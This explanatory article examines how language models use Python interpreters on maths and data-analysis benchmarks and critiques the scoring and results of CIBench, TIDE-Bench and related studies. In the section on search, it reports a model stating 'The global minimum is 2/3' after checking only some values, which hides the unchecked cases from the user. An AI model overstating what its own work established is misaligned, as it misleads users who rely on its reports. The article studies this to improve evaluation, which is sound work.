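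The judge also checked for specific faults in the solutions to problems that a model solved both with and without Python. With Python, logical errors were more common in all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, while errors in algebra and arithmetic were less common in four. The gap in reasoning quality also tended to widen as the number of calls grew, although harder problems may have led to both more calls and weaker arguments.

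The researchers also read 70 correct solutions themselves, the ten most suspicious from each model, and found the fault in 54.3% of them. Because they chose the most suspicious solutions, this figure does not estimate how common the fault is overall.

They tried two remedies, both on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results "only as helpful hints" and derive the solution mathematically. This raised the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7% but lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better responses came from the prompt with the extra sentence, and the worse ones were rewritten versions that relied on tool output. This raised the win rate to 58.2% and accuracy slightly, to 27.6%. The step score fell under both remedies. Since the better and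 worse responses differed in how much reasoning they spelled out, some of the higher win rate may come from fuller write-ups rather than sounder arguments.

### When a search is enough

An AIME problem requires only a whole number, so a contestant who found it by search would have met the requirement. A search would also be enough for a user who only needs to know how many necklaces there are. A program that checks every case is arguably better evidence for that number than a page of group theory in which any term could be wrong.

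This defence applies better to the necklace program than to the minimisation, where the model checked only a sample of infinitely many values. It could have accurately reported that "the search found nothing below 2/3", and a user could have decided whether that was good enough. Instead it wrote "The global minimum is 2/3", which doesn't tell the user that some values went unchecked.

Models can also wrongly generalise from simple cases without using an interpreter. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they did so in 59.7% of solutions on average, sometimes while reaching the right answer.

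### Calls that add nothing

Some tool calls help neither to find an answer nor to justify it. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, define tool overuse as calling a tool when the model could have answered without it or when the tool cannot help. They ran 16 models eight times without tools on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and counted a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts. When given Python, the models called it an average of 0.93 times per simple problem. Among the six leading commercial and open models tested through an online interface, access to Python lowered average accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on the others from 16.4% to 46.0%.

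The sorting probably exaggerates both changes, because Zeng and colleagues appear to use the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to set the baseline. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem and succeeds in six of eight attempts. The problem enters the simple group with a score of 75%, but the next eight attempts will average 50% even if the tool has no effect. In the harder group, some problems scored low through bad luck, so their scores will tend to rise. GLM-4.6 gained 28.4 points in that group while averaging 0.10 calls per problem. At most a tenth of its attempts can have included a call, so code can account for no more than about 10 of those points.

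In their training experiments, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers raised its calls on AIME problems from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. When they then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution, the average number of calls across three benchmarks fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. About two-thirds of this model's calls had therefore added very little to its accuracy.

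Models also skip calls that they need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2% of the problems and missed a necessary one on 3.5%. The figures for Llama-3.2-3B were 15.0% and 39.0%. An instruction to make fewer calls would therefore suit Qwen3-8B but probably harm Llama-3.2-3B.

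Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, estimated what wasteful calls cost in computing. For each turn, their measure adds

P + γ × L × D

where P is the number of tokens the model has to read, D is the number it writes, L is the length of the context so far, and γ is a constant for the model and hardware. A call late in a long solution is expensive because the server may have to process the whole context again afterwards. They describe four patterns and measured each where it was most distinct:

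| Pattern | Model and benchmark | Share of rollouts | Cost relative to rollouts without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Finding the answer first, then running code to confirm it | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Mixing different tools, such as search and Python | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, WebInstruct-Verified | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Running code that fails or prints nothing | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
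| Writing calls in the wrong format | Tongyi DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100% | not available |

In one example of the first pattern, a reasoning model had to find the probability that a lottery player who won a prize had won the grand prize. It counted 115 winning draws in words, got 1/115, and rechecked the count several times. It then wrote a Python program to count them again, which didn't change the answer. Such checks are worthwhile when they catch a mistake, as GPT-4's code checks sometimes did on MATH.

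Wrong rollouts cost more than correct ones on most of the benchmarks. Su and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and a weak one. After they controlled for difficulty, the correlation between cost and accuracy was −0.04.

### Ignoring good output and accepting bad output

When a program's result contradicts a model's own reasoning, the model's answer can follow either one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to classify more than 32,000 rollouts by models trained to use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong rollouts contained such a conflict, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of four models and four benchmarks, at least 15% of errors came after the code had returned a correct result.

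One of these problems asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The program returned 17, but the model had already reached 18 in its written reasoning and gave 18 as its answer.

These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often overruling the tool is a mistake. When a model rightly rejects the result of a faulty program, the rollout is probably correct and therefore not counted here. Some models may also have overruled the tool because of their instructions. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one family of models in the study, lets the model choose whether to believe the result.

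As a remedy, Xu and colleagues calculate the model's confidence in its code,

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the highest probability that the model gives to any token at position i. If C is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or reasoning. This raised the average accuracy of eight models on five benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points. However, a model can be confident in code that answers the wrong question. The one-line search with 2ⁿ − 3 is so simple that it would probably pass the threshold, and the harness would then tell the model to believe a misleading result.

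Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the opposite fault. They gave 14 models 300 one-step calculations, such as a logarithm or a division, and secretly altered every number that the interpreter returned. They changed its size by a factor of between 1.01 and 2 and, in half of the problems, changed its sign too. On average, the models gave the false result as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without a tool. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided but accepted the false result on 60.2% of those. Muse Glimmer-30B accepted it on only 4.7% of the problems it could solve unaided.

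Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of the rollouts in which they then gave the false answer, and in most of these they had also written down the correct value. Prompting six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their acceptance of false results from 40.2% to 30.4%, without lowering accuracy when the outputs were genuine.

The two studies tested different models on very different problems, so they don't contradict each other. But simply training models to trust tools more could remove some of the errors Xu and colleagues describe and cause more of those Yang and colleagues found.

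### Two process measures from TIDE-Bench

Reading thousands of rollouts is slow, so some benchmarks score the process automatically. CIBench does this for data analysis, and TIDE-Bench does it for mathematics and factual questions. One of TIDE-Bench's measures, tool supportedness, is meant to show whether the final answer is based on what the tools returned. An answer counts as supported if it appears in a tool's output, shares enough words with that output, or, in mathematics, equals a number in it.

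An answer can match the program's output even if the model didn't use that output. Qwen3-4B's answer of 8 to the square-root question counts as supported because its program returned 8, but the model had already listed the eight integers and could have counted them itself. The measure can also miss cases where the model did use the output. In the problem about "good" integers, a model could derive the general rule from the program's output and then work out the final sum in words. Its answer would not appear in the output, so it might count as unsupported.

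Altering the tool's output is a more direct test of whether a model's answer depends on it. *CodeV* (2025), a study of models that use code to examine images, reports that its trained model changed its final answer in about 8–10% of cases where researchers altered the images the tool returned, compared with roughly 1–5% for two other models. This test can understate dependence, because the model often switched to reasoning in text and still reached the same answer.

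TIDE-Bench's other measure is tool efficiency. For each question i with at least one call, Li and colleagues divide the quality of the answer, qᵢ, by the number of calls, cᵢ, and then average the results:

tool efficiency = average of qᵢ/cᵢ over questions with cᵢ > 0

In mathematics, q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky call that gives the right answer scores 1, while three calls that reach the same answer through a calculation, a correction and a check score 1/3. Over many questions, a model that makes one call per question and is right half the time scores 0.5, which is higher than the 0.33 scored by a model that makes three calls per question and is always right.

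Leaving out questions without calls also means that a model's efficiency can be based on very few questions. GPT-5.4 has an efficiency of 0.369, close to Tool-Star's 0.395. But GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.012 calls per question, so its figure is based on fewer than 40 of the 3,000 questions, while Tool-Star averaged more than one call per question.

### Which claims need the rollouts

Final-answer accuracy from a matched comparison is enough to support the claim that access to Python led to more correct answers. For a user who can check an answer independently, that may be all that matters. Accuracy is much weaker evidence that a model can justify its answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares three models with similar final-answer accuracy and reports large differences in the validity of their proofs. Only 59.5% of o3's correct answers came with a valid proof. In *IMProofBench* (2025),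 a benchmark of research-level problems, the correlation between final-answer scores and human grades for proofs was 0.51.

The gap may be smaller for newer models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that it shrinks for the best and largest ones. Accuracy alone can't show whether it also shrinks when those models can run code.

Claims about how a model used its interpreter need other evidence:

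| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can justify its answers | Graded proofs or derivations |
| Its answers depend on the code's output | Repeated runs with altered output |
| Its calls were worth their cost | Runs with fewer calls allowed, with accuracy and computing cost for each |
| It knows when to believe a result | Its responses to both correct and false output |

Evaluators who read rollouts to judge the reasoning should include a random sample of correct answers as well as the suspicious ones. A random sample of 100 gives the share of unjustified answers to within about 10 percentage points. The 70 solutions from PYMATH can't be used to estimate this share because they were picked by hand.

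## How CIBench works and what models scored on it

A program scores every step of the data analyses in CIBench by comparing the interpreter's output, whether a number, text or a chart, with a reference output. It does not assess the model's reasoning. The scores depend heavily on the comparison method, and each of the three methods can score a wrong result higher than a right one.

### Building the tasks

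Zhang and colleagues started with ten Python libraries. Pandas handles tables, Matplotlib and Seaborn draw charts, NLTK processes language, OpenCV processes images, and SciPy covers mathematics and statistics. The other four, Scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and LightGBM, train predictive models. They asked GPT-4 for 50 topics per library, then repeatedly sampled a library and a topic and had it write a notebook about them. Their prompt asked for 10 to 15 connected steps, ordered from easiest to hardest, each with an instruction, working code and a result that a program could compare.

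GPT-4 received further prompts to make the instructions shorter and more exact. Each instruction had to contain enough detail for any reasonable programmer to get the same output, without naming the function to use. Brevity and exactness conflict most for charts, because a programmer makes many small choices that no short instruction can cover.

GPT-4 also kept choosing the same datasets, such as the Titanic passenger list and the Iris flower measurements. To add variety, Zhang and colleagues wrote template tasks that can be reused with a different dataset by replacing the dataset and column names. They filled the templates with both data that GPT-4 made up and datasets published in the previous year. Finally, they checked the tasks by hand. The reference output had to be valid and unambiguous, data files had to be under 50 megabytes, and each step would ideally finish within a minute.

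| Subset | Numbers | Text | Charts | Code only has to run | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notebooks generated by GPT-4 | 210 | 76 | 466 | 208 | 960 |
| Templates in English | 147 | 20 | 161 | 142 | 470 |
| Templates in Chinese | 147 | 20 | 161 | 142 | 470 |
| Total | 504 | 116 | 788 | 492 | 1,900 |

CIBench has exactly 1,900 questions, although Zhang and colleagues write "1900+" elsewhere. Only 1,430 are distinct, because the Chinese templates are translations of the English ones. The 234 tasks average about eight questions each, so the finished notebooks are shorter on average than the ones GPT-4 was told to write. For about a quarter of the questions, the scoring program checks only that the code runs.

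### A notebook about penguins

One of the printed templates uses a dataset of penguin measurements that comes with Seaborn:

| Step | Instruction | Reference output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the data and drop rows with missing values | None |
| 2 | Plot the distribution of flipper length, coloured by species | Chart |
| 3 | Fill the area under the lines and mark the mean with a vertical line | Chart |
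| 4 | Plot flipper length together with body mass, coloured by species | Chart |
| 5 | Fill the areas in that plot and add a legend | Chart |

Every later step uses the table from step 1, so a model has to keep track of the table's name and whether it removed the incomplete rows. Leaving those rows in would hardly show, because it would change the mean flipper length from 200.97 to 200.92 millimetres and move the line in step 3 by less than a pixel.

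Step 2 doesn't specify the type of chart. The reference code draws a histogram with a smooth curve on top, but a smooth curve alone would also show the distribution and would better fit the phrase "under the lines" in step 3.

In step 5 the reference code doesn't do what the instruction asks. It leaves out the option that makes Seaborn fill the contours, and its legend command produced a warning that there was nothing to label. A model that followed the instruction exactly would draw a different plot from the reference and lose marks.

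### End-to-end and oracle mode

In end-to-end mode, the context for each question contains the model's own earlier code and results, including any mistakes. If the model called the penguin table `df` in step 1, it has to use `df` in step 2. If step 1 failed, it has to find and fix the error before it can plot anything.

In oracle mode, the context contains the correct code for the earlier steps, so a model that fails step 1 still sees a correct solution before it starts step 2. Zhang and colleagues compare this to working with a person who supplies corrections. At one point they describe the correct code as help given when the model fails, but in their description of the method it is in the context throughout.

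Supplying correct code for earlier steps keeps early mistakes from spoiling later work, but it also gives the model worked examples, so the difference between the two modes reflects both effects. For instance, the reference code for step 2 may show that the notebook uses histograms, which lets the model match the style in step 3. It also shows a proper call to the interpreter. Zhang and colleagues liken the mode with reference code to few-shot prompting, in which a prompt includes solved examples.

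The model has an interpreter in both modes, so neither score, nor the difference between them, measures how much the interpreter helps. Most of the questions would be impossible without one. For example, a model can't chart data on 333 penguins without running code.

### Whether the code runs

Two of CIBench's measures describe the process. The tool-call rate is the share of questions on which the model follows the instructions for calling the interpreter. The executable rate is the share on which its code runs without errors.

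A user posted a copy of the evaluation platform's scoring code to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the title *Upload 2667 files*, though it may differ from the version used for the published scores. This copy counts only the last interpreter call for each question, so a model whose first attempt crashes can still get full credit by fixing the code. Zhang and colleagues allow up to three attempts. The copy also treats a question with no interpreter call as a failure, even if the model answers correctly in words.

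The last-call rule discourages the checking that helped GPT-4 on MATH. If a model computes the correct mean and then runs more code that confirms it by printing `True`, the scoring program doesn't find the number in the last output and marks the question wrong.

### Scoring numbers and text

For a numerical question, the same scoring code gives credit if the output equals the reference or contains it as a string. If the reference is 5, a model gets credit for printing "Mean: 5", but also for answering 15. If the reference is 0.35, the code rejects 0.3478, even though it rounds to 0.35.

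For tables and other text, Zhang and colleagues use ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading automatic summaries. The copied code uses ROUGE-1 by default, which counts shared words without regard to their order. If the model's output has a words, the reference has b words, and they have m in common, then

ROUGE-1 = 2m / (a + b)

This is 1 when both texts contain the same words and 0 when they share none. A number counts as a word. Suppose the reference is a table of penguins by species, after removing incomplete rows:

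| species | count |
|---|---:|
| Adelie | 146 |
| Chinstrap | 68 |
| Gentoo | 119 |

It contains eight words, counting the headings. Here is how four possible answers would score:

| Model's output | Correct? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Same table with rows and columns swapped | Yes | 1.00 |
| Same table with the rows numbered 0, 1 and 2 | Yes | 16/19 = 0.84 |
| One count wrong | No | 14/16 = 0.88 |
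| Counts for Adelie and Chinstrap exchanged | No | 1.00 |

Changing a table's layout doesn't lower the score as long as the words stay the same. Including row numbers, which Pandas prints by default, lowers it more than a wrong count does. Swapping two counts in an otherwise correct table makes the table false but leaves the score perfect, because all the right words are still there. ROUGE-2, a related metric that counts pairs of neighbouring words, would penalise the swap, but it would also penalise the harmless change of layout. Comparing the tables cell by cell, after matching up the labels, would avoid both problems.

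### Scoring charts

Charts make up more than half of the questions with a scored output. Zhang and colleagues compare them by structural similarity, a measure from image processing that was designed for judging how far an image has deteriorated. It slides a small window over both pictures and compares the pixels inside. For one position of the window and one colour channel, the score is

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)]

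where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the two pictures, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when both pictures get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants a and b keep the formula stable when a window is almost black or completely flat. The first factor in the numerator and the denominator compares brightness, and the second compares patterns. Identical windows score 1, and the chart's score is the average over all windows and channels. The copied code first stretches the model's picture to the size of the reference.

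Nothing in the formula refers to bars, axes or data. Consider a bar chart of 400 by 300 pixels with five blue bars that cover 30% of the picture. A model draws the same chart correctly, but in orange. The white background still matches perfectly. Inside the bars there is no pattern, so the score depends only on brightness. Matplotlib's standard blue has a red value of 31 and its orange has 255, and the formula gives

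2 × 31 × 255 / (31² + 255²) = 0.24

The green values are nearly equal and score almost 1, while the blue values score 0.15. The average inside the bars is about 0.46. The whole chart scores roughly 0.82, allowing for some loss along the edges.

If another model uses the right blue but draws one of the shorter bars at half its proper height, only 3% of the picture changes. The score is about 0.98, much higher than that of the correct orange chart. By the same rough calculation, a chart with axes and no bars would score about the same as the orange one.

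An error in the tallest bar could have a much larger effect, because Matplotlib scales the axis to fit it. If that bar is too high, all the others are drawn shorter and their edges move. A visualisation score of 64 is an average similarity, not the percentage of charts that were right. A missing chart counts as 0, and a correct chart can score well below 100.

To defend their use of structural similarity, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, rate charts from a subset of the tasks on a scale of 1 to 10. They describe a strong correlation between its ratings and structural similarity but give no coefficient in the text. The correlation is weak support for the metric because they had rejected GPT-4V as the regular judge, which they considered expensive and ineffective.

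The rating prompt is also unsuited to finding the wrong bar. GPT-4V received the question and the model's chart but no reference chart, so it would have missed the error too unless it could work out the correct heights from the question. The prompt also reserved scores above 6 for charts with some aesthetic appeal. The two methods' scores could correlate simply because both are low for models that often fail to draw anything. In a proper test of the metric, people would compare pairs like the orange chart and the chart with the wrong bar, and decide which one answers the question.

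*DataSciBench* (2025), a later data-science benchmark, uses a vision-language model to judge charts against written criteria. Such a judge can accept stylistic differences, such as orange bars, but it needs the data or a reliable reference to identify an incorrect bar.

### The scores from 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so it always chose its most likely next token. They cited this setting in place of error bars, but it removes only most of the variation between repeated runs and none of the uncertainty from testing a limited number of questions.

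The CIBench paper gives the number of models tested as 19 in some places and 24 in others, but its main results cover 24. The table below shows eight of them, with arrows from end-to-end mode to oracle mode. The last column is the mean of the six output scores, three from each mode.

| Model | Executable rate (%) | Numeric accuracy (%) | Text score | Chart score | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
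| GPT-4-1106-preview | 98.6 → 97.7 | 77.8 → 77.5 | 78.9 → 81.6 | 64.0 → 73.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 → 94.8 | 74.1 → 81.7 | 79.0 → 79.7 | 61.1 → 71.6 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.1 → 82.8 | 64.9 → 72.9 | 55.7 → 74.2 | 63.6 → 62.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.6 → 84.5 | 55.6 → 60.4 | 70.8 → 83.7 | 54.6 → 61.4 | 64.4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 82.2 → 81.0 | 47.5 → 60.4 | 67.2 → 85.0 | 47.1 → 56.7 | 60.6 |
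| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.0 → 83.0 | 40.7 → 59.2 | 48.5 → 77.2 | 47.7 → 62.5 | 56.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 77.7 → 70.4 | 52.6 → 48.1 | 64.6 → 44.3 | 51.8 → 42.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.8 → 41.5 | 10.1 → 22.4 | 10.4 → 31.2 | 17.4 → 24.8 | 19.4 |

The best open model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 10 points lower than GPT-4-1106-preview, released in November 2023. Open models did well on mathematics and statistics with SciPy and had the most trouble with the libraries for training predictive models.

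GPT-4's code almost always ran, but more than a fifth of its numerical answers in end-to-end mode were wrong. Its code crashed on 1.4% of all questions, or about 27 of the 1,900, while it got about 112 of the 504 numerical questions wrong. Even if every crash happened on a numerical question, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from code that ran. The scoring program may have rejected some correct values over rounding. In the other cases, the code ran without an error but gave a wrong value, like the marble program that returned 15.

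Weaker models failed at an earlier stage. Llama-2-7B-Chat called the interpreter properly on 80.6% of questions, but its code ran on only 28.8%. The executable rate is informative for models like this, but GPT-4's was already close to the maximum in 2024, so further progress would have to appear in its output scores.

The overall average can mislead because text counts for a third of it, although there are only 116 text questions and 788 charts. The larger Llama-3 model averaged only 1.1 points higher than the smaller one, but its numeric accuracy was 9.3 points higher in end-to-end mode and 12.5 points higher in oracle mode. The smaller model scored 15.1 and 9.5 points higher on text in those modes, which offset most of the larger model's lead. Given how ROUGE treats row numbers and headings, the difference on text could come from how the models printed their tables. The numeric scores are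 therefore more useful than the average for choosing between the two models for numerical work.

In end-to-end mode, GPT-4 scored 64.0 on charts and Llama-3-70B scored 63.6, even though GPT-4's code ran more often. There is little sign that GPT-4 gained an advantage from the reference charts, although 466 of the 788 come from notebooks it generated and structural similarity favours a model that draws in the same style.

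### Who gained from oracle mode

Numeric accuracy rose in oracle mode for 21 of the 24 models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can perform better with human interaction, but the gains have several possible causes.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's numeric accuracy was 18.5 points higher in oracle mode than in end-to-end mode, and its tool-call rate rose from 75.9% to 96.8%. If a question without a call scores zero, and if the model called the interpreter equally often on all types of question, then it correctly answered about 54% of the numerical questions on which it made a call in end-to-end mode and 61% in oracle mode. On those assumptions, making more calls accounts for about 11 of the 18.5 points, and better code, or a better table to work from, accounts for the other 7. The model mainly needed to see how to call the interpreter, which an example in the prompt might have taught it just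 as well.

When GPT-4 was given correct code for the earlier steps, its chart score rose by 9.1 points, while its numeric accuracy barely changed, from 77.8% to 77.5%. The chart score more likely rose because GPT-4 could see in the reference code which chart type, colours and settings the scoring program would compare its work with. If the correct code had mainly helped by replacing GPT-4's own mistakes, its numeric accuracy should have improved too.

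InternLM2-7B-Chat did worse with the correct code in its context. Its numeric accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or about 23 questions, which might be chance, but its text score fell by 20.3 points and its chart score by 8.9. Its tool-call rate stayed above 99%, so it was still using the right format. Its code crashed more often, perhaps because it was worse at continuing someone else's program than its own. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the drop. Reading the rollouts would show whether the model confused variable names, copied earlier code or stopped printing its results.

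### GPT-4's errors, sorted by hand

Zhang and colleagues also sorted errors by GPT-4-1106-preview into four types:

| Type of error | Share (%) | Number, if the sample was 47 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning: faulty logic on a complex problem | 40.4 | 19 |
| Instruction following: ignoring part of the request | 31.9 | 15 |
| Code: basic programming mistakes | 23.4 | 11 |
| Hallucination: using things that don't exist | 4.3 | 2 |

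The CIBench paper doesn't state how many errors its authors read, but 47 is the smallest number that fits the percentages exactly. If the sample was that size, the 95% margin of error on the largest share is about 14 percentage points, and reasoning errors outnumber instruction errors by only four. The figures support the conclusion that hallucination was rare, but they can't establish whether reasoning or instruction errors were more common.

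The boundaries between the types are also unclear. Three of the eight printed examples fail because the code uses an undefined name, yet each appears under a different type. An undefined `max_corners` is an instruction error, an undefined `vocab` is a hallucination, and an undefined `plt`, the usual short name for Matplotlib's plotting module, is a code error. A second person might well have sorted them differently, and Zhang and colleagues do not report checking for this.

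Another "hallucination" is `early_stopping_rounds`, a setting the model passed to LightGBM's training function. The function accepted this setting until version 4 of the library removed it, and CIBench's sandbox has version 4.1.

One reasoning error was subtler. The task was to group a table by weight, average each group, and count the columns that correlate negatively with weight. The model grouped the table correctly and chose the right statistic, but its code then looked for correlations with the column `Weight`. Pandas turns the column it groups by into row labels, so `Weight` was no longer a column and the code crashed.

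At least six of the eight examples end in an error message, which makes them easy to print and explain. But they can't be typical of GPT-4's failures on numerical questions, because most of those failures came from code that ran.

### Two sets of scores for InternLM2

InternLM2's developers published CIBench scores in March 2024, four months before the CIBench paper appeared. They come from the same laboratory as the benchmark and describe it as their team's work. Their scores cover only the template tasks, and their average is the mean of the English and Chinese results. The CIBench paper also includes results on other tasks, and its average is the mean over three types of output and two modes.

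| Model | Developers, English | Developers, Chinese | Developers' average | Paper, end-to-end mode only | Paper's average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 56.0 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 57.1 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 56.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 44.7 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 42.6 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 51.4 | 60.4 |

The two averages rank some models differently. Mixtral-8x7B is 7.4 points behind InternLM2-7B-Chat by the developers' average but 9.7 points ahead by the paper's. The size of the gap can also change. InternLM2-7B-Chat leads Qwen1.5-7B-Chat by 13 points in the developers' average and by 1.4 in the paper's. Comparing InternLM2's score from one source with a competitor's from the other could therefore mislead a reader.

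The fourth column of scores, the mean of the three output scores in end-to-end mode, helps explain the disagreement. For 10 of the 11 models in both lists, it is within about 3 points of the developers' English score, so the developers probably used only end-to-end mode. If so, the two averages differ because one adds a Chinese test to these scores and the other adds oracle mode. Mixtral is the exception, with a gap of almost 9 points that neither addition explains.

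In both sources, the smaller InternLM2 model did slightly better than the larger one on English questions in end-to-end mode. The larger model scored higher only when the average included Chinese questions or runs with the reference code. The CIBench paper also reports Chinese results separately. Most models scored slightly lower in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Qwen-72B-Chat scored much lower.

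### Limits and later benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues name two main limits of CIBench. It covers only Python, and its metrics work poorly for tasks such as training a PyTorch model or anything that involves randomness. For example, one question asks the model to train a network for three passes over the data and display the final loss, a measure of its error, to two decimal places. Training usually starts from random values, so two correct programs can print different losses, and a correct answer could be marked wrong. Fixing the random seed in the instruction or accepting any loss within a reasonable range would help.

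The published scores are also old. The last listed update to Zhang and colleagues' code was in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the newest model in their results is GPT-4o. OpenCompass, the platform they ran the tests on, still lists CIBench as a supported dataset, so evaluators can run it on current models. They would need to keep the old library versions and scoring code to compare their results with those from 2024, and the chart scores would still be hard to interpret.

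Later data-analysis benchmarks have different rules. On the prompts that *DataSciBench* collected itself, GPT-4o had a success rate of 19.8% and GPT-4-Turbo 17.3%, far below their CIBench averages. A success rate gives no partial credit for a chart that resembles the reference, so these lower figures don't mean the models had got worse.

*CITBench* (2026), a test of interactive work with tables, includes newer open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Its scoring can give a zero when the model's table doesn't match the reference, even where ROUGE would give most of the marks. To save computing time, the evaluators ran only half of the offline tasks and a quarter of the interactive ones. They retried requests that failed because of network problems and left those failures out of the scores.

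## What a notebook session measures that single questions do not

A MATH problem contains everything a model needs to solve it, and the answer has no effect on the next problem. In a notebook session, each new question also depends on the model's earlier work. For example, a model that analyses a shop's orders in a dozen steps has to do at least five things that a single question would not require.

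### Five demands of a session

A notebook session measures whether a model keeps track of variables and changes to the data. For example, in step 2 a model might convert the `price` column from pence to pounds by dividing it by 100 and storing the result under the same name. If it reruns that whole block in step 5 to correct a chart in it, it divides the prices a second time. Python reports no error, but every later price total is a hundred times too small. When a single question only requires the model to load the file and compute one total, the model has no chance to make this mistake.

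The model also has to build on earlier steps. Step 3 defines regular customers as those with at least ten orders, and in step 6 the model must calculate their share of revenue. Step 6 can't be answered without that definition. An evaluator could add the definition to step 6, but that step would then test only the calculation.

A notebook session also tests whether a model uses output from much earlier steps. In step 1, the model prints a summary of the table, which shows a minimum delivery time of −1 days. Deliveries don't come up again until step 9, which asks for the average delivery time. A model that uses the summary will treat −1 as probably standing for a missing value and leave those rows out. A single question could use the same table, but it couldn't place the result eight steps before the request.

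Repairing an error can mean redoing several steps. In the marble problem, each repair changed one answer. But suppose the shop's revenue in step 8 is twice the figure from step 3 because a faulty merge in step 4 duplicated every row. The model has to trace the fault back to step 4, rebuild the table and redo everything that used it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of AI systems for data analysis, that such faults often cause no error message, and that a message may show only a later symptom. CIBench gives some evidence on simpler repairs. Zhang and colleagues found that most models improved noticeably when given a second attempt after seeing the interpreter's feedback.

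The fifth demand is to follow instructions that change. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, built long data analyses around such changes. The short session below adapts their examples:

| Request | Cutoff the model should use |
|---|---:|
| Define active users as those with at least 10 visits | 10 |
| Compare how many active users return in each region | 10 |
| From now on, use 20 visits as the cutoff | 20 |
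| Recompute the result as if the cutoff were 5 | 5 |
| Count the active users in each region | 20 |
| Go back to the original definition and count again | 10 |

The fifth request doesn't mention a cutoff. The model has to realise that 5 applied only to the previous request and that 20 applies again. If the request stood alone and stated the cutoff, the model wouldn't have to keep track of anything.

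### How errors accumulate

Suppose a session has 12 steps, the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right if all its earlier work is right, and one error spoils every later step. Step k is then correct only if the model has made no mistake so far, which has a probability of 0.9ᵏ. The model completes the whole session correctly 0.9¹², or 28%, of the time. The average share of correct steps is

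(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹²)/12 = 0.54

The average score rises from 54% to 90% if the evaluator supplies correct earlier work before each step, as in CIBench's oracle mode. The model is equally good at a single step in both cases, so the 36-point gap comes entirely from accumulated errors.

Real analyses usually fall between these extremes. Some steps are independent of each other. In the penguin notebook, every chart needs the table from step 1, but the chart in step 4 doesn't need the one in step 2. A model may also notice an error and repair it before going on.

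| How errors spread | Average share of steps correct (%) |
|---|---:|
| Any error spoils every later step | 54 |
| Only an error in step 1 spoils later steps | 82 |
| Any error spoils later steps, but the model has a 50% chance of repairing the damage before each one | 83 |
| No error affects another step | 90 |

In all four cases, the model completes only 28% of sessions without an error, which is the chance that 12 independent steps all succeed at 90% each. This figure also assumes that every session is equally hard. If the model never fails in half of the sessions and has an 80% success rate per step in the other half, it still averages 90% per step from correct starting points, but 53% of its sessions are flawless. Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine the number of flawless sessions, so an evaluator has to count them directly.

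### CIBench's step counts and correlations

Zhang and colleagues sorted their results into three groups by number of steps to see whether length affected scores. All 18 models in this analysis scored lowest in the group with more than four steps.

| Model | Up to 2 steps | 2 to 4 steps | More than 4 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.7 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
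| Qwen-72B | 60.7 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.3 | 67.1 | 42.0 |
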